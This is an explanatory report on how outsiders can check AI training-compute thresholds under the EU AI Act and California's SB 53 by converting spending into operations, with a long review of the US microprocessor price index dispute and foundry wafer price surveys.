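# Public hardware price data and the verification of AI compute thresholds

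## Compute thresholds and the prices used to check them

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies to an AI model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, using large amounts of text, images or other data. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. The largest models need so many operations that laws state thresholds in powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP, which is ten trillion trillion operations.

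FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs per second. For example, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, mistakenly defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", which leaves out how long the machines ran.

A developer can calculate its own total compute. Outsiders (journalists, researchers, rival firms, sometimes regulators) often know only roughly how much the developer spent, so they need a price for computing hardware to convert dollars into operations. Official statistics, industry surveys and commercial indexes have all supplied such prices, but some no longer do.

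### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for using compute as a trigger. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern that researchers describe with "scaling laws". A developer can estimate the compute before training and knows it before release, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Outside experts or the cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. And because compute costs money, a high threshold applies to rich companies and spares small ones.

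Compute is not a measure of danger. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that thresholds are attractive mainly because they easily, though imperfectly, identify the systems that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, cite the researcher Sara Hooker's objection that compute is a doubtful stand-in for risk and that any fixed number may soon be obsolete. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year. Erben and colleagues accept much of this, but reply that a threshold should find only the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day, and that EU law also lets officials classify a smaller model as risky on other grounds. They would raise the EU threshold tenfold because they expect the present one to catch more models than the regulator can examine.

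### The thresholds in force

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model has passed or will pass this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold. A lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to determine whether a model counts as general-purpose.

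These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers, a fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, mainly postponed deadlines for other kinds of AI system and left the core requirements unchanged (National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*).

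California set its threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The law sets no minimum training cost, unlike California's earlier SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. It does set a revenue threshold, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to disclose their practices while public bodies check the claims, and lists which companies to cover among the matters California still has to settle.

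California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that New York and Illinois have adopted the same 10^26 threshold, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that their laws start on 1 January 2027. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, several bills in Congress would add federal duties, but none has passed. So in December 2026 an outsider checking a claim can compare it with two main thresholds, 10^25 for the EU and 10^26 for California.

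### Three ways to estimate a run

An AI chip is a processor built or used for training and running AI models, typically a graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data centre. The most direct way to estimate training compute is to multiply the developer's chip-hours, converted to seconds, by each chip's advertised peak speed and by utilisation, the share of that peak the run achieved. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another; Erben and colleagues put it at 20% to 60% for language models. In the European Commission's example, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

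A second way to estimate training compute uses the model's design and data, and requires no knowledge of the hardware. A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it, so training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In designs where only part of the model is active for any one token, only the active parameters count. The shortcut works well even at large scale. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the shortcut and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

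Developers have the data to estimate compute from either the hardware or the model's design, and the Commission lets them use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A regulator with legal powers can ask for the same records and compare the two estimates. It could also seek billing data from the cloud company, although Erben and colleagues doubt that current EU law clearly allows this. They note that the two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two, and they would treat estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong with the report.

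Checking a threshold is much harder for anyone without such powers. Few developers report training compute, and many treat model size and the quantity of data as trade secrets. Where a company does publish its parameters and token count, as Meta did, those figures are a better basis for an outsider's estimate than prices. Otherwise the only available figure may be a sum of money from an interview, a leak or the company's accounts.

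### From dollars to operations

The money method replaces the developer's log of chip-hours with a guess at how many chip-hours the money bought:

F = (S / p) × 3600 × P × u

Here F is training compute in FLOP, S is spending on computing in dollars, p is the price of one chip for one hour, P is the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s and u is utilisation. Dividing S by p gives chip-hours, and multiplying by 3600 converts them to chip-seconds. The rest of the arithmetic is the same as in the hardware method.

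Suppose a developer spends $50 million renting chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, close to that of an H100, and runs them at a utilisation of 0.35, so that each chip delivers 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At $2 an hour, the developer gets 25 million chip-hours, or 9 × 10^10 chip-seconds, and the run uses about 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the EU threshold. At $8 an hour, it gets only 6.25 million chip-hours, and the total falls to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. The total equals the threshold at $6.30 an hour.

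Utilisation is also uncertain, and it can change the result almost as much. The table shows the compute that $50 million buys, with P held at 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Price per chip-hour | Utilisation 0.20 | Utilisation 0.35 | Utilisation 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| $4 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| $8 | 4.5 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

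Every cell in the table is below 10^26 FLOP, so the choice of price doesn't affect whether this run crosses California's threshold. It affects whether the run crosses the EU threshold only because $50 million buys about 10^25 FLOP. A developer that spent $1 billion on the same chips would be far over the EU threshold at any price in the table.

Peak speed depends on the number format. Erben and colleagues note that a chip typically runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts every operation equally whatever its format, so P has to be the peak for the format the developer used. Spending is harder to determine. The Commission's count includes, for example, the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the developer discarded, but it excludes safety testing, exploratory research and failed experiments. A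 budget quoted in the press may combine all of these with salaries, which makes S, and therefore F, too large. If the developer owns its chips, it pays no hourly price, so the estimator has to construct one by spreading the purchase price and running costs over the chips' working life.

One published conversion shows how much the cost estimate depends on such choices. Erben and colleagues equate 10^25 FLOP with a training cost of roughly $7 million. With a utilisation of 0.35, the formula gives an implied price of about 88 cents per chip-hour. At $2 an hour, the same compute would cost about $16 million.

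### What a price has to measure

Rearranged, the formula is spending multiplied by operations per dollar. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the second factor hardware price performance and use it to convert dollars invested into a budget of operations. They report that it doubled about every two years for AI chips between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, an analyst who uses a two-year-old figure will underestimate the compute bought by about half.

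A price series has to track how much computing speed a dollar buys. The average price of a chip does not, because the chips people buy change over time. In an invented example, everyone buys chip A in the first year, which costs $10,000 and runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. In the second year everyone buys chip B, which costs $20,000 and runs at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The average price of a chip has doubled, while the price of a given amount of speed has halved. Someone with $100 million could buy 10^19 FLOP/s in the first year and 2 × 10^19 in the second. An analyst who uses the second-year price but still assumes the speed of chip A will estimate that the second buyer can get 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a quarter of the true amount.

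A quality-adjusted price removes the part of a price change that comes from better or worse products. Speed is the obvious feature to adjust for, but memory and the connections between chips also matter, and careful statisticians can weigh these features differently. The standard techniques either compare the price of an identical product in two periods (a matched-model index) or use regression to separate price from product features (a hedonic index).

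A single chip may have more than one price in the same month. The list price is what a seller posts, and the transaction price is what a buyer pays. A customer who orders thousands of chips or signs a long contract can often get a discount that neither side announces. If a cloud company posts $8 an hour and charges its largest customer $2, the first and last rows of the table describe the same run, and only the $2 row is right. Using list prices therefore underestimates a large developer's compute, which is the opposite of the error caused by an inflated budget.

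Some of the longest-running price data come from further up the supply chain. Many chip designers own no factories and pay a company called a foundry to make their chips. Foundries make many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer, and they charge by the wafer. A wafer costs more on a newer technology node, or generation of manufacturing technology, which fits more circuitry into the same area. Wafer prices help to show what a chip costs to make, but the price of a finished product also includes memory, assembly and the designer's profit. Wafer prices also need adjusting for quality, because the average can rise as customers move to newer nodes even while the price at every node is falling.

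A price series that an outsider uses in the formula should be open, or at least cheap enough that a second person can repeat the calculation. It should be updated regularly, since hardware prices change quickly and the relevant price is the one in force when the developer rented or bought its chips. The publisher should state the method, including which chips and contract lengths the series covers and how it handles new chip models; otherwise nobody can tell whether a rise reflects more expensive computing or a switch to better chips. The series should also record prices that buyers actually paid. This is the hardest condition to meet, because an index of posted rates can be free, current and well documented and still be well above what the largest buyers pay, and those buyers are the most likely to train models near a threshold.

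## The US price index for microprocessors, unpublished from 2015

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) once published a price series for microprocessors, the general-purpose chips at the centre of desktop computers, laptops and servers, that met several of these conditions. The BLS released it free every month as part of the Producer Price Index (PPI), a family of about 10,000 indexes of the prices that US producers receive. Most AI developers use GPUs instead, but statisticians face much the same problems in measuring the prices of either, because the makers of both keep improving their products and may give large customers discounts.

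An index gives a rate of change, not a price in dollars. An analyst who knows what a chip cost in 2009 can use the index to estimate what the same computing power cost in 2013. Any error in the yearly rate compounds over those four years.

*A New Approach for Quality Adjusting PPI Microprocessors*, by the BLS economists Sawyer and So (2017), examined why the microprocessor index had begun to fall so much more slowly. According to the 2018 revision, the index fell by an average of 38.14% a year from 2000 to 2009 and by only 4.21% a year from 2010 to 2014. A price halves in about 17 months at the first rate and in 16 years at the second. Either chips had almost stopped becoming better value, or the index no longer captured the improvement.

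### Comparing each chip with itself

BLS adjusts the PPI for quality. If a luggage maker replaces vinyl trim with leather, BLS subtracts the value of the better trim from the price rise. It is much harder to put a value on a new processor design, so for microprocessors BLS used a matched-model index. In its simplest form, the calculation takes every chip on sale in both periods, divides its later price by its earlier price to get a ratio r, and averages the ratios:

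I = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

If three chips cost $100, $200 and $400 in January and $90, $170 and $400 in April, the April-to-January price ratios are 0.90, 0.85 and 1.00. Their geometric mean is about 0.915, so the index falls by 8.5%. A chip that Intel launches in March has no January price, so it doesn't count until the next comparison. A chip that Intel withdraws in March has no April price, so it is left out of this one.

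BLS never published a full account of how it did this for microprocessors. Based on a brief conversation with BLS officials in 2014, the economist Kenneth Flamm concludes in *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018) that the agency probably used a weighted selection of products from Intel's price sheets. Intel, the dominant producer, posted wholesale prices for trays of 1,000 chips and usually updated them every four to eight weeks.

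*How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) offers stronger evidence that Intel's posted prices drove the index. The paper builds a matched-model index from Intel's posted desktop prices alone. From 2009 to 2013, this index fell by 5% a year and the official index by 6%. From 2000 to 2013, both fell by 28% a year. The official index also covered laptop and server chips and other manufacturers, but these made little difference to the trend.

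### Static pricing

A matched-model index works well as long as old chips get cheaper when better ones arrive. If Intel launches a faster chip at the price of an existing one, few people will buy the older chip unless Intel cuts its price. The size of the cut shows roughly how much buyers value the extra speed, and the cut enters the index.

During the 2000s Intel made fewer of these cuts, at least on its price sheets. Byrne and colleagues found that every desktop chip Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within four quarters. The share was about 60% for chips introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20% for those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, followed Intel's list through 2019 and found that prices changed even less. Between the last quarter of 2016 and the first quarter of 2017, for example, Intel added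 23 processors and did not change the price of any of the 125 it kept on sale.

This is static pricing, in which a product keeps the same price from launch to withdrawal and prices change only when products are replaced. Adams and Sawyer give the example of the i3-2100, which Intel listed at $120 from early 2011 until it discontinued the chip in early 2013. Its successor, the i3-3210, had the same number of cores (two) and the same amount of cache (fast on-chip memory), but it ran at 3.20 GHz instead of 3.10, drew 55 watts instead of 65, and cost $117. The price per gigahertz fell by about 5.5%. A strict matched-model index would show no change, because neither chip's own price moved.

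Adams and Sawyer report that Intel processors listed at $200 to $299 averaged 3,484 on PassMark, a common speed test, in early 2009 and 11,221 in late 2019. If the average price within that band stayed about the same, the price per unit of measured speed fell by roughly 10% a year. A matched-model index would have shown almost none of this decline.

Byrne and colleagues describe two possible reasons why Intel's posted prices stopped moving. Intel may have kept charging the old prices to earn more from older models, or it may have continued discounting privately while its price sheets became less informative. The public data fit both explanations because Intel does not release the prices it receives for each chip.

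### Using regression instead

A hedonic index doesn't need a chip to have two prices, because its regression uses the prices of all the chips on sale, old and new. Byrne and colleagues took two adjacent years at a time and fitted this equation to Intel's posted prices:

ln(P) = a + b × ln(S) + d × D + u

P is the price of a chip and S is its score on a benchmark, a standard speed test. D is a "time dummy", equal to 0 for prices from the first year and 1 for prices from the second, and u is what the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip. The coefficient d measures how much the price of a chip with a given score changed between the two years, and exp(d) − 1 gives that change as a percentage. A new chip that offers more speed for the same money lowers d even if no existing chip gets cheaper.

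For the four pairs of years from 2009–2010 to 2012–2013, the estimates of d were −0.438, −1.027, −0.450 and −0.251, or price falls of about 35%, 64%, 36% and 22%. Their average is −0.54, and exp(−0.54) is about 0.58, so prices fell by about 42% a year. The official index fell by 6% a year over the same period. Computing power that cost $1,000 in 2009 would have cost about $113 in 2013 by the hedonic estimate and about $780 by the official one. This sevenfold difference would change any forecast of when a fixed compute threshold becomes cheap to reach.

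Byrne and colleagues also ran the regression with technical features, such as clock speed, number of cores and cache, in place of the benchmark score. The table shows their estimates of the average annual price fall under each approach. "Early prices" are the first four quarterly prices of each chip.

| Method | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
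| Benchmark score, early prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Benchmark score, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical features, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Technical features, all prices | 41% | 25% | 12% |

While Intel was still cutting the prices of old chips, every method gave similar estimates. After 2004, the estimates depend heavily on how economists measure quality. For 2009 to 2013, measuring quality by technical features instead of a benchmark reduces the estimated price decline from 42% to 14%. Using all prices instead of only early ones reduces it from 42% to 27%.

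Byrne and colleagues prefer a benchmark because it measures what the user gets from a chip, whereas technical features are design inputs whose importance changes. Until about 2004, Intel made chips faster mainly by raising the clock speed. Then heat became a problem, clock speeds levelled off, and Intel added cores and improved their design. A regression that relies on clock speed will find little progress after that point. The quality improvement implied by Byrne and colleagues' own technical-features regression was completely flat from 2010 to 2013, which they considered implausible because speed tests showed continued gains.

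They also point to the prices of new chips. If performance is rising and quality-adjusted prices are flat, each generation of chips must cost more than the last. But the average posted price of Intel's new desktop chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. This is good evidence that the official index understated the decline, though it does not establish that the true figure was 42%.

The argument for using only early prices is that Intel's discounts are uncertain. If Intel privately discounted older chips, their posted prices were too high, and a regression that included them would understate the fall in prices. If Intel charged the posted prices, older chips became poor value and probably sold in small numbers, but without sales data a regression gives them as much weight as the best sellers. Using only early prices reduces both problems, but assumes that any discounts on new chips stay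 fairly constant over time.

### How much the choice of features matters

Sawyer and So tested the 42% estimate by rebuilding it from Intel's public price sheets. In their revised version, using the single benchmark score and early prices produced a fall of 45.11% a year from 2009 to 2013, close to the original estimate. They then changed the measure of quality.

The score that Byrne and colleagues used comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation that publishes speed tests. SPEC's "speed" score measures how fast a chip completes one task at a time, while its "rate" score measures how much work it does when running many tasks at once. Sawyer and So compare three Intel chips with two, four and eight cores, priced at $117, $339 and $999. The chips' speed scores are almost identical, at 73, 71 and 72, but their rate scores are 132, 183 and 328,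 which follow the prices much better.

This helps explain the very large estimate. In Byrne and colleagues' regressions for 2009 to 2013, b is about 2.6, so a chip with a 10% higher speed score sold for about 28% more. If the next year's chips score 10% higher at the same price, the regression counts this as a 22% price fall. But buyers were probably paying some of that 28% for extra cores and cache, which expensive chips also tend to have. With the rate score, b drops to about 1.6 and the estimated price decline shrinks to 29.92% a year. Byrne and colleagues had reported that the two scores gave very similar results, so the two teams also disagree on this narrower point.

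Sawyer and So then used nine variables: both SPEC scores, cores, threads (the number of instruction sequences a chip can run at once), two measures of clock speed, cache per core, power consumption and built-in graphics. Their estimate of the annual price decline shrank to 8.77%. After adjustment for the number of variables, the regression explained 96% of the variation in price, compared with about 65% when it used the speed score alone. Standard tests showed that the added variables mattered in every pair of years.

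To see how much the result depended on their choice of variables, they ran the regression with all 512 possible combinations of the nine variables. The estimated price fall averaged 14.35% a year. Using the speed score alone gave the largest fall, but most other combinations explained prices better. They also cite a review by the hardware website AnandTech, which found that Intel's processors became only about 25% faster in total between 2011 and 2015.

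The 42% estimate therefore looks too high, but a better fit does not settle the matter. A regression can explain well why one chip costs more than another in the same year or two without capturing how much chips have improved. In the nine-variable version, chips with a higher speed score sell for less once the other variables are accounted for, which is hard to believe as a description of what buyers want. The variables overlap so much that the regression can't separate their effects cleanly. Byrne and colleagues had the same trouble when they combined the SPEC score with technical features, and the coefficient on the score was positive and significant in fewer than half of their regressions.

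Flamm sides with Sawyer and So. He argues that a chip's price depends on what it costs to make as well as what it does for the user, and that two chips with the same score can have quite different production costs. A single score is also based on a fixed mix of tasks, although people's use of computers changes. He shows that technical features explain about 99% of the variation in SPEC scores, so in his view the score adds very little information.

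That last result is weaker evidence against Byrne and colleagues than it seems, because Flamm's regression includes a separate adjustment for each of about 30 Intel chip designs. These adjustments capture improvements between designs that clock speed, cores and cache do not. A price regression with only the technical features could still miss those improvements.

### Did list prices reflect what people paid?

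Flamm also tested whether Intel had started to discount older chips privately. He compared Intel's list prices with 1,580 monthly observations of prices advertised by internet retailers for 163 Intel desktop processors from 2000 to 2010. He reasoned that if hidden discounts on older chips had grown after 2006, retail prices should have started to fall further below list prices as a chip aged.

He found no such change. When Intel cut a list price by 10%, the retail price fell by about 7.7%, and retail prices fell by a further 0.6% or so for each month of a chip's age. Both patterns were much the same before and after 2006. When list prices were flat, retail prices tended to be flat too.

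Byrne and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this argument. They argued that small buyers might pay the posted price while large computer makers get discounts, in which case retail prices are no guide to what the large makers pay. They cite a report that Intel gave Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007. Flamm accepts that his test can't directly rule out a change in the prices that large computer makers paid, though he thinks resale between large and small buyers should keep the two markets connected. About 20% of Intel's processors by volume were sold through the boxed channel, which supplies retailers and small computer makers.

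Another limit is that Flamm's retail prices end around the start of 2011, just as static pricing became most common, so they cover little of 2009 to 2013, when the estimates differ most.

His own hedonic index, which uses technical features, fell by only 2.9% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014, slightly less than the official index, which fell by 3.7%. He thinks much of the slowdown was real. Chip manufacturing was no longer getting cheaper as quickly, and from about 2010 Intel was working to raise its profit margins while its main rival, AMD, offered much weaker competition. Anyone converting a large developer's spending into computing power mainly needs to know what big customers paid, and neither side's data can establish that.

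### Why the index disappeared

The last published figure for the separate microprocessor index is for March 2015. Sawyer and So say only that the index no longer met the PPI's publication standards. Flamm, who dates the end to April 2015, writes that BLS stopped "apparently because of confidentiality concerns". The two explanations are compatible, since protecting companies that supply data is one purpose of such standards. Neither account gives the exact limit the index failed to meet.

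Companies give BLS their prices in confidence, so the agency must not publish a number that would let a reader work out one company's data. Statistical agencies commonly require a minimum number of companies behind each figure and limit any one company's share of it.

When one company dominates a market, a published price index can reveal its price changes to a competitor. In an invented example, company A has 80% of a market, company B has 15% and company C has 5%, and the agency publishes an index that weights each company's price change by its share. The index falls by 6%. B knows that its own prices fell by 10%, which accounts for 1.5 points of the fall, so A and C together account for the other 4.5 points. B doesn't know C's price change, but if C's prices fell by between 0% and 20%, C accounts for at most 1 point. B can then work out that A's prices fell by between 4.4% and 5.6%.

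If five companies have 20% each and the index again falls by 6%, B's own 10% cut accounts for 2 points, which leaves 4 points among the other four companies. A's prices could have fallen by 20% while the others stayed the same, or A's could have stayed the same while another company's fell by 20%, so B learns very little about A.

An agency that withheld any index in which one company had more than half the weight (again an invented limit) would publish the index with five equal companies and withhold the one that A dominates. Requiring more companies would not be enough on its own. If five companies with 1% each replaced C, the index would have seven companies and B could still estimate A's price change just as closely.

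Intel's position in the microprocessor market looks much more like A's than like that of one of five equal producers. Sawyer and So attributed the slowdown in the index mainly to the pricing of "a heavily weighted producer", which they did not name. If BLS did rely on Intel's public price sheets, withdrawing the index protected little confidential information, since Byrne and colleagues could reproduce its trend without any. But BLS may also have used confidential data, such as sales, to weight the prices. An outsider could still build a substitute from the price sheets, but would have to choose among methods that produced estimates from 6% to 42% a year.

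### The method in use now

BLS continued to measure microprocessor prices after 2015 and still includes them in its broader semiconductor index, which it kept publishing. In January 2018 it began using a time-dummy regression for desktop processors in that index. According to Adams and Sawyer, the regression compares adjacent quarters, excludes processors more than 15 months old, and uses a selected set of features.

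The method is a compromise between the two sides of the dispute. It takes the time dummy and the emphasis on newer chips from Byrne and colleagues, and the use of several technical features from their critics. It always includes a benchmark score, from PassMark instead of SPEC. BLS chooses the other features by cross-validation. It fits each candidate regression to part of the data, tests how well the regression predicts the prices in the rest, and keeps the one that predicts best. This makes it harder for an analyst to pick a regression because of the result it gives.

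Sawyer and So applied the method to 2009–2017 and found that desktop processor prices fell by 10.95% a year, or 10.69% with another way of choosing the features. They calculated that, with this method, the microprocessor index would have fallen by about 39% between January 2009 and March 2015, instead of 31%. The broad semiconductor index would have changed little, falling by about 31% instead of 29% between 2009 and the start of 2017. Desktop processors are only a small part of that index, so an outsider who can see only the broad index can't infer processor prices from it.

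In a 2025 paper in *Business Economics*, Adams and Sawyer tested whether BLS had chosen a good formula. They created large artificial markets that resembled Intel's product list in particular quarters, with static prices for continuing chips. They drew samples as small as the real ones and compared several hedonic formulas with the price change in the whole artificial market. For one quarter in late 2017, a matched-model index showed no change, while the hedonic formulas showed falls of 1.7% to 2.1% on the actual data.

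The simple time-dummy formula was the most accurate of the hedonic formulas on these small samples, even when accuracy was measured against another formula's result for the whole market. More elaborate versions can in principle follow the market more closely, but about a hundred processors is too little data for them. In the 2017 simulation, a version with separate terms for chips that enter and leave the market became more accurate than the simple formula only at around 500 observations.

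Even so, the typical error of the simple formula was about 1.1 percentage points in a quarter when prices fell by about 1.6%. In a simulation of 2014, when prices hardly changed, assuming no change was often more accurate than any of the regressions. Adams and Sawyer also stress that no formula can be singled out as giving the true rate of price change. Their results support the BLS choice for a small market with static prices, but Adams and Sawyer don't test whether Intel's list prices were what customers paid.

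Adams and Sawyer write about the microprocessor index in the present tense and describe the regression as "currently used" for it, but they do not say that BLS has resumed publishing the index separately. BLS may be using the method only within the broad semiconductor index. In July 2025 BLS announced that it would end about 350 producer price indexes, including those for hosiery, candles, venetian blinds, and magnetic and optical media. None of them is for semiconductors, so the cuts did not remove the broad index, and they do not explain why BLS stopped publishing the microprocessor series ten years earlier.

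## Prices paid for finished wafers at contract chip factories

Intel designed its processors and made them in its own factories, so its price sheets did not give a separate price for manufacturing. Most AI chips are designed by one company, such as Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon, and made by another, usually the foundry Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Because the designer and the foundry are independent companies, the price of a finished wafer is the closest thing to a market price for making a chip.

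Wafer prices can also help outsiders estimate how many chips exist, because dividing a foundry's revenue by the price per wafer gives the number of wafers it sold.

### From a wafer to a chip

Since foundries charge by the wafer, the designer also pays for the chips on it that don't work. The cost of one working chip is therefore

c = W / (N × Y)

where W is the price of the wafer, N is the number of chips that fit on it and Y is the yield, the share of those chips that work. N is smaller than the wafer's area divided by the chip's area, because rectangular chips leave unused space at the edge of a round wafer. A common approximation, for a wafer of diameter d and a chip of area A, is

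N ≈ πd² / (4A) − πd / √(2A)

Nvidia's B200 AI chip contains two silicon dies of about 800 mm² each. For a 300 mm wafer, the formula gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, assumes a wafer price of $17,000 and a yield between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. At 60%, about 38 dies work, so the wafer cost is about $443 per working die and $885 for the two in a B200.

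The table shows the cost of the two dies at other wafer prices and yields.

| Wafer price | Yield 40% | Yield 60% | Yield 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $1,250 | $833 | $714 |
| $18,500 | $1,445 | $964 | $826 |
| $20,000 | $1,563 | $1,042 | $893 |

The dies are a small part of the B200's production cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the dies at $900 and the packaging, which joins them to the memory, at $1,100. About $1,000 more covers dies and memory that Nvidia loses when packaging fails. The estimate excludes research, software and Nvidia's profit. Nvidia reportedly sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000.

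Even in the most expensive case in the table, the wafer cost per chip is about 5% of a $30,000 selling price. If TSMC doubled its price and Nvidia passed on exactly the extra cost, buyers would pay only about 3% more for a B200. So an outsider who knows the wafer price still can't work out what a developer paid for its chips.

The $17,000 figure is an estimate that Epoch AI drew from press reports, analysts and company disclosures. A separate Epoch AI dataset uses a median of $18,500 for 4 nm wafers, which include the B200's.

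### The survey of buyers

Some wafer prices used to come directly from buyers. In May 2001 the Fabless Semiconductor Association, a trade group for companies that design chips but own no factories, released its first quarterly survey. Semiconductor Business News' *New survey shows foundry pricing paid by fabless chip companies* (2001) reports average prices of $2,569 for a 0.25-micron wafer and $457 for a 0.80-micron wafer, where the micron figure is the size of the smallest feature on the chip. The association took the prices from each company's most recent purchase order in the quarter and weighted the averages by the number of wafers. Its director said no other survey focused on such transaction prices.

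A single average covered many kinds of wafer. *Wafer prices fall 6% in Q1, FSA says* (Semiconductor Business News, 2003) reports that the average price paid by 134 companies fell by 6% in the first quarter of 2003. *Market Research* (Silicon Semiconductor) reports that the average hardly changed in the next quarter, when 114 companies answered. More than 26% of orders from companies without factories included 0.18-micron technology, against 16% of orders from companies that also made their own chips. The average could therefore change because different companies answered or because they ordered different wafers, even if no foundry changed a price.

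The association later became the Global Semiconductor Alliance (GSA). Its announcement of the first-quarter 2011 survey, which Microwave Journal published, gave only percentage changes for wafers. Median prices of standard 200 mm and 300 mm wafers had risen by about 5% in a quarter. Companies that subscribed to the report got a database with results by technology and number of layers.

The survey continued for at least another year and a half. Prices fell 4.1% for 200 mm wafers and 3.6% for 300 mm wafers in the last quarter of 2011, according to Solid State Technology's *Semiconductor wafer fab utilization rates bucked expectations in late 2011*. The last public trace of the survey is a November 2012 press release, reposted as *study released on ic foundry market* (2012), with results for the third quarter of that year. The GSA does not appear to have announced an end to the survey, which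 may have stopped or continued privately. Either way, non-subscribers had already lost access to the dollar prices by 2011. Another trade group ended its quarterly report on factory capacity in early 2012 after the set of participating companies changed, according to *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012).

### What the contracts showed

The best public evidence from the survey is in *Quality-Adjusted Price Measurement* (2017), by the economists Byrne, Kovak and Michaels. The paper uses 6,916 individual responses from 2004 to 2010, covering about 20% of the wafers that foundries made worldwide. Each response gave the price paid, the country of the foundry, the wafer size, the line width (feature size) and the number of layers.

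The average price per wafer was $1,321 in 2004 and $1,126 in 2010, a fall of only 15%. Over the same period, buyers moved to better wafers, as the share of 300 mm wafers rose from 3% to 20% and line widths shrank. In the economists' regression, a wafer with 65 nm features cost about twice as much as a 180 nm wafer of the same size and complexity. If every feature shrinks in proportion, the 65 nm wafer holds nearly eight times as many features.

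Buyers also paid less per wafer on larger orders, about 12% less when they ordered ten times as many. But the data can't show what prices the largest customers negotiated, because they do not identify the buyers.

Prices for technically identical wafers also differed by country, with Chinese foundries charging 17% less on average than Taiwanese ones. A standard matched-model index treats Chinese and Taiwanese wafers as separate products, so it leaves out a new Chinese wafer at first, just as it leaves out a newly launched Intel chip. If customers then move to the cheaper foundry, the index doesn't include their savings. Leaving out the savings is correct only if the lower price exactly reflects lower quality.

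Byrne, Kovak and Michaels needed to find out how much of the price gap was due to quality. They reasoned that a new foundry must offer a discount because switching is expensive. A set of masks, the patterned plates used to print circuits, costs more than $1 million, and a customer can't take it to another foundry. But most chip designs stay in production for five years or less, so after five years most customers who were tied to the original foundry have moved on to new designs and can choose freely. A price gap that remains after five years probably reflects quality.

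In the data, the gap narrowed with time, as this argument predicts. After five years the Chinese price was about 91.5% of the Taiwanese one, so the economists counted each Chinese wafer as 0.915 of a Taiwanese wafer. For Singapore the figure was 0.956. Their index compares the cost of an equivalent wafer in two periods:

I = (Sₜ / Eₜ) / (Sₜ₋₁ / Eₜ₋₁)

S is total spending and E is the number of wafers after this adjustment.

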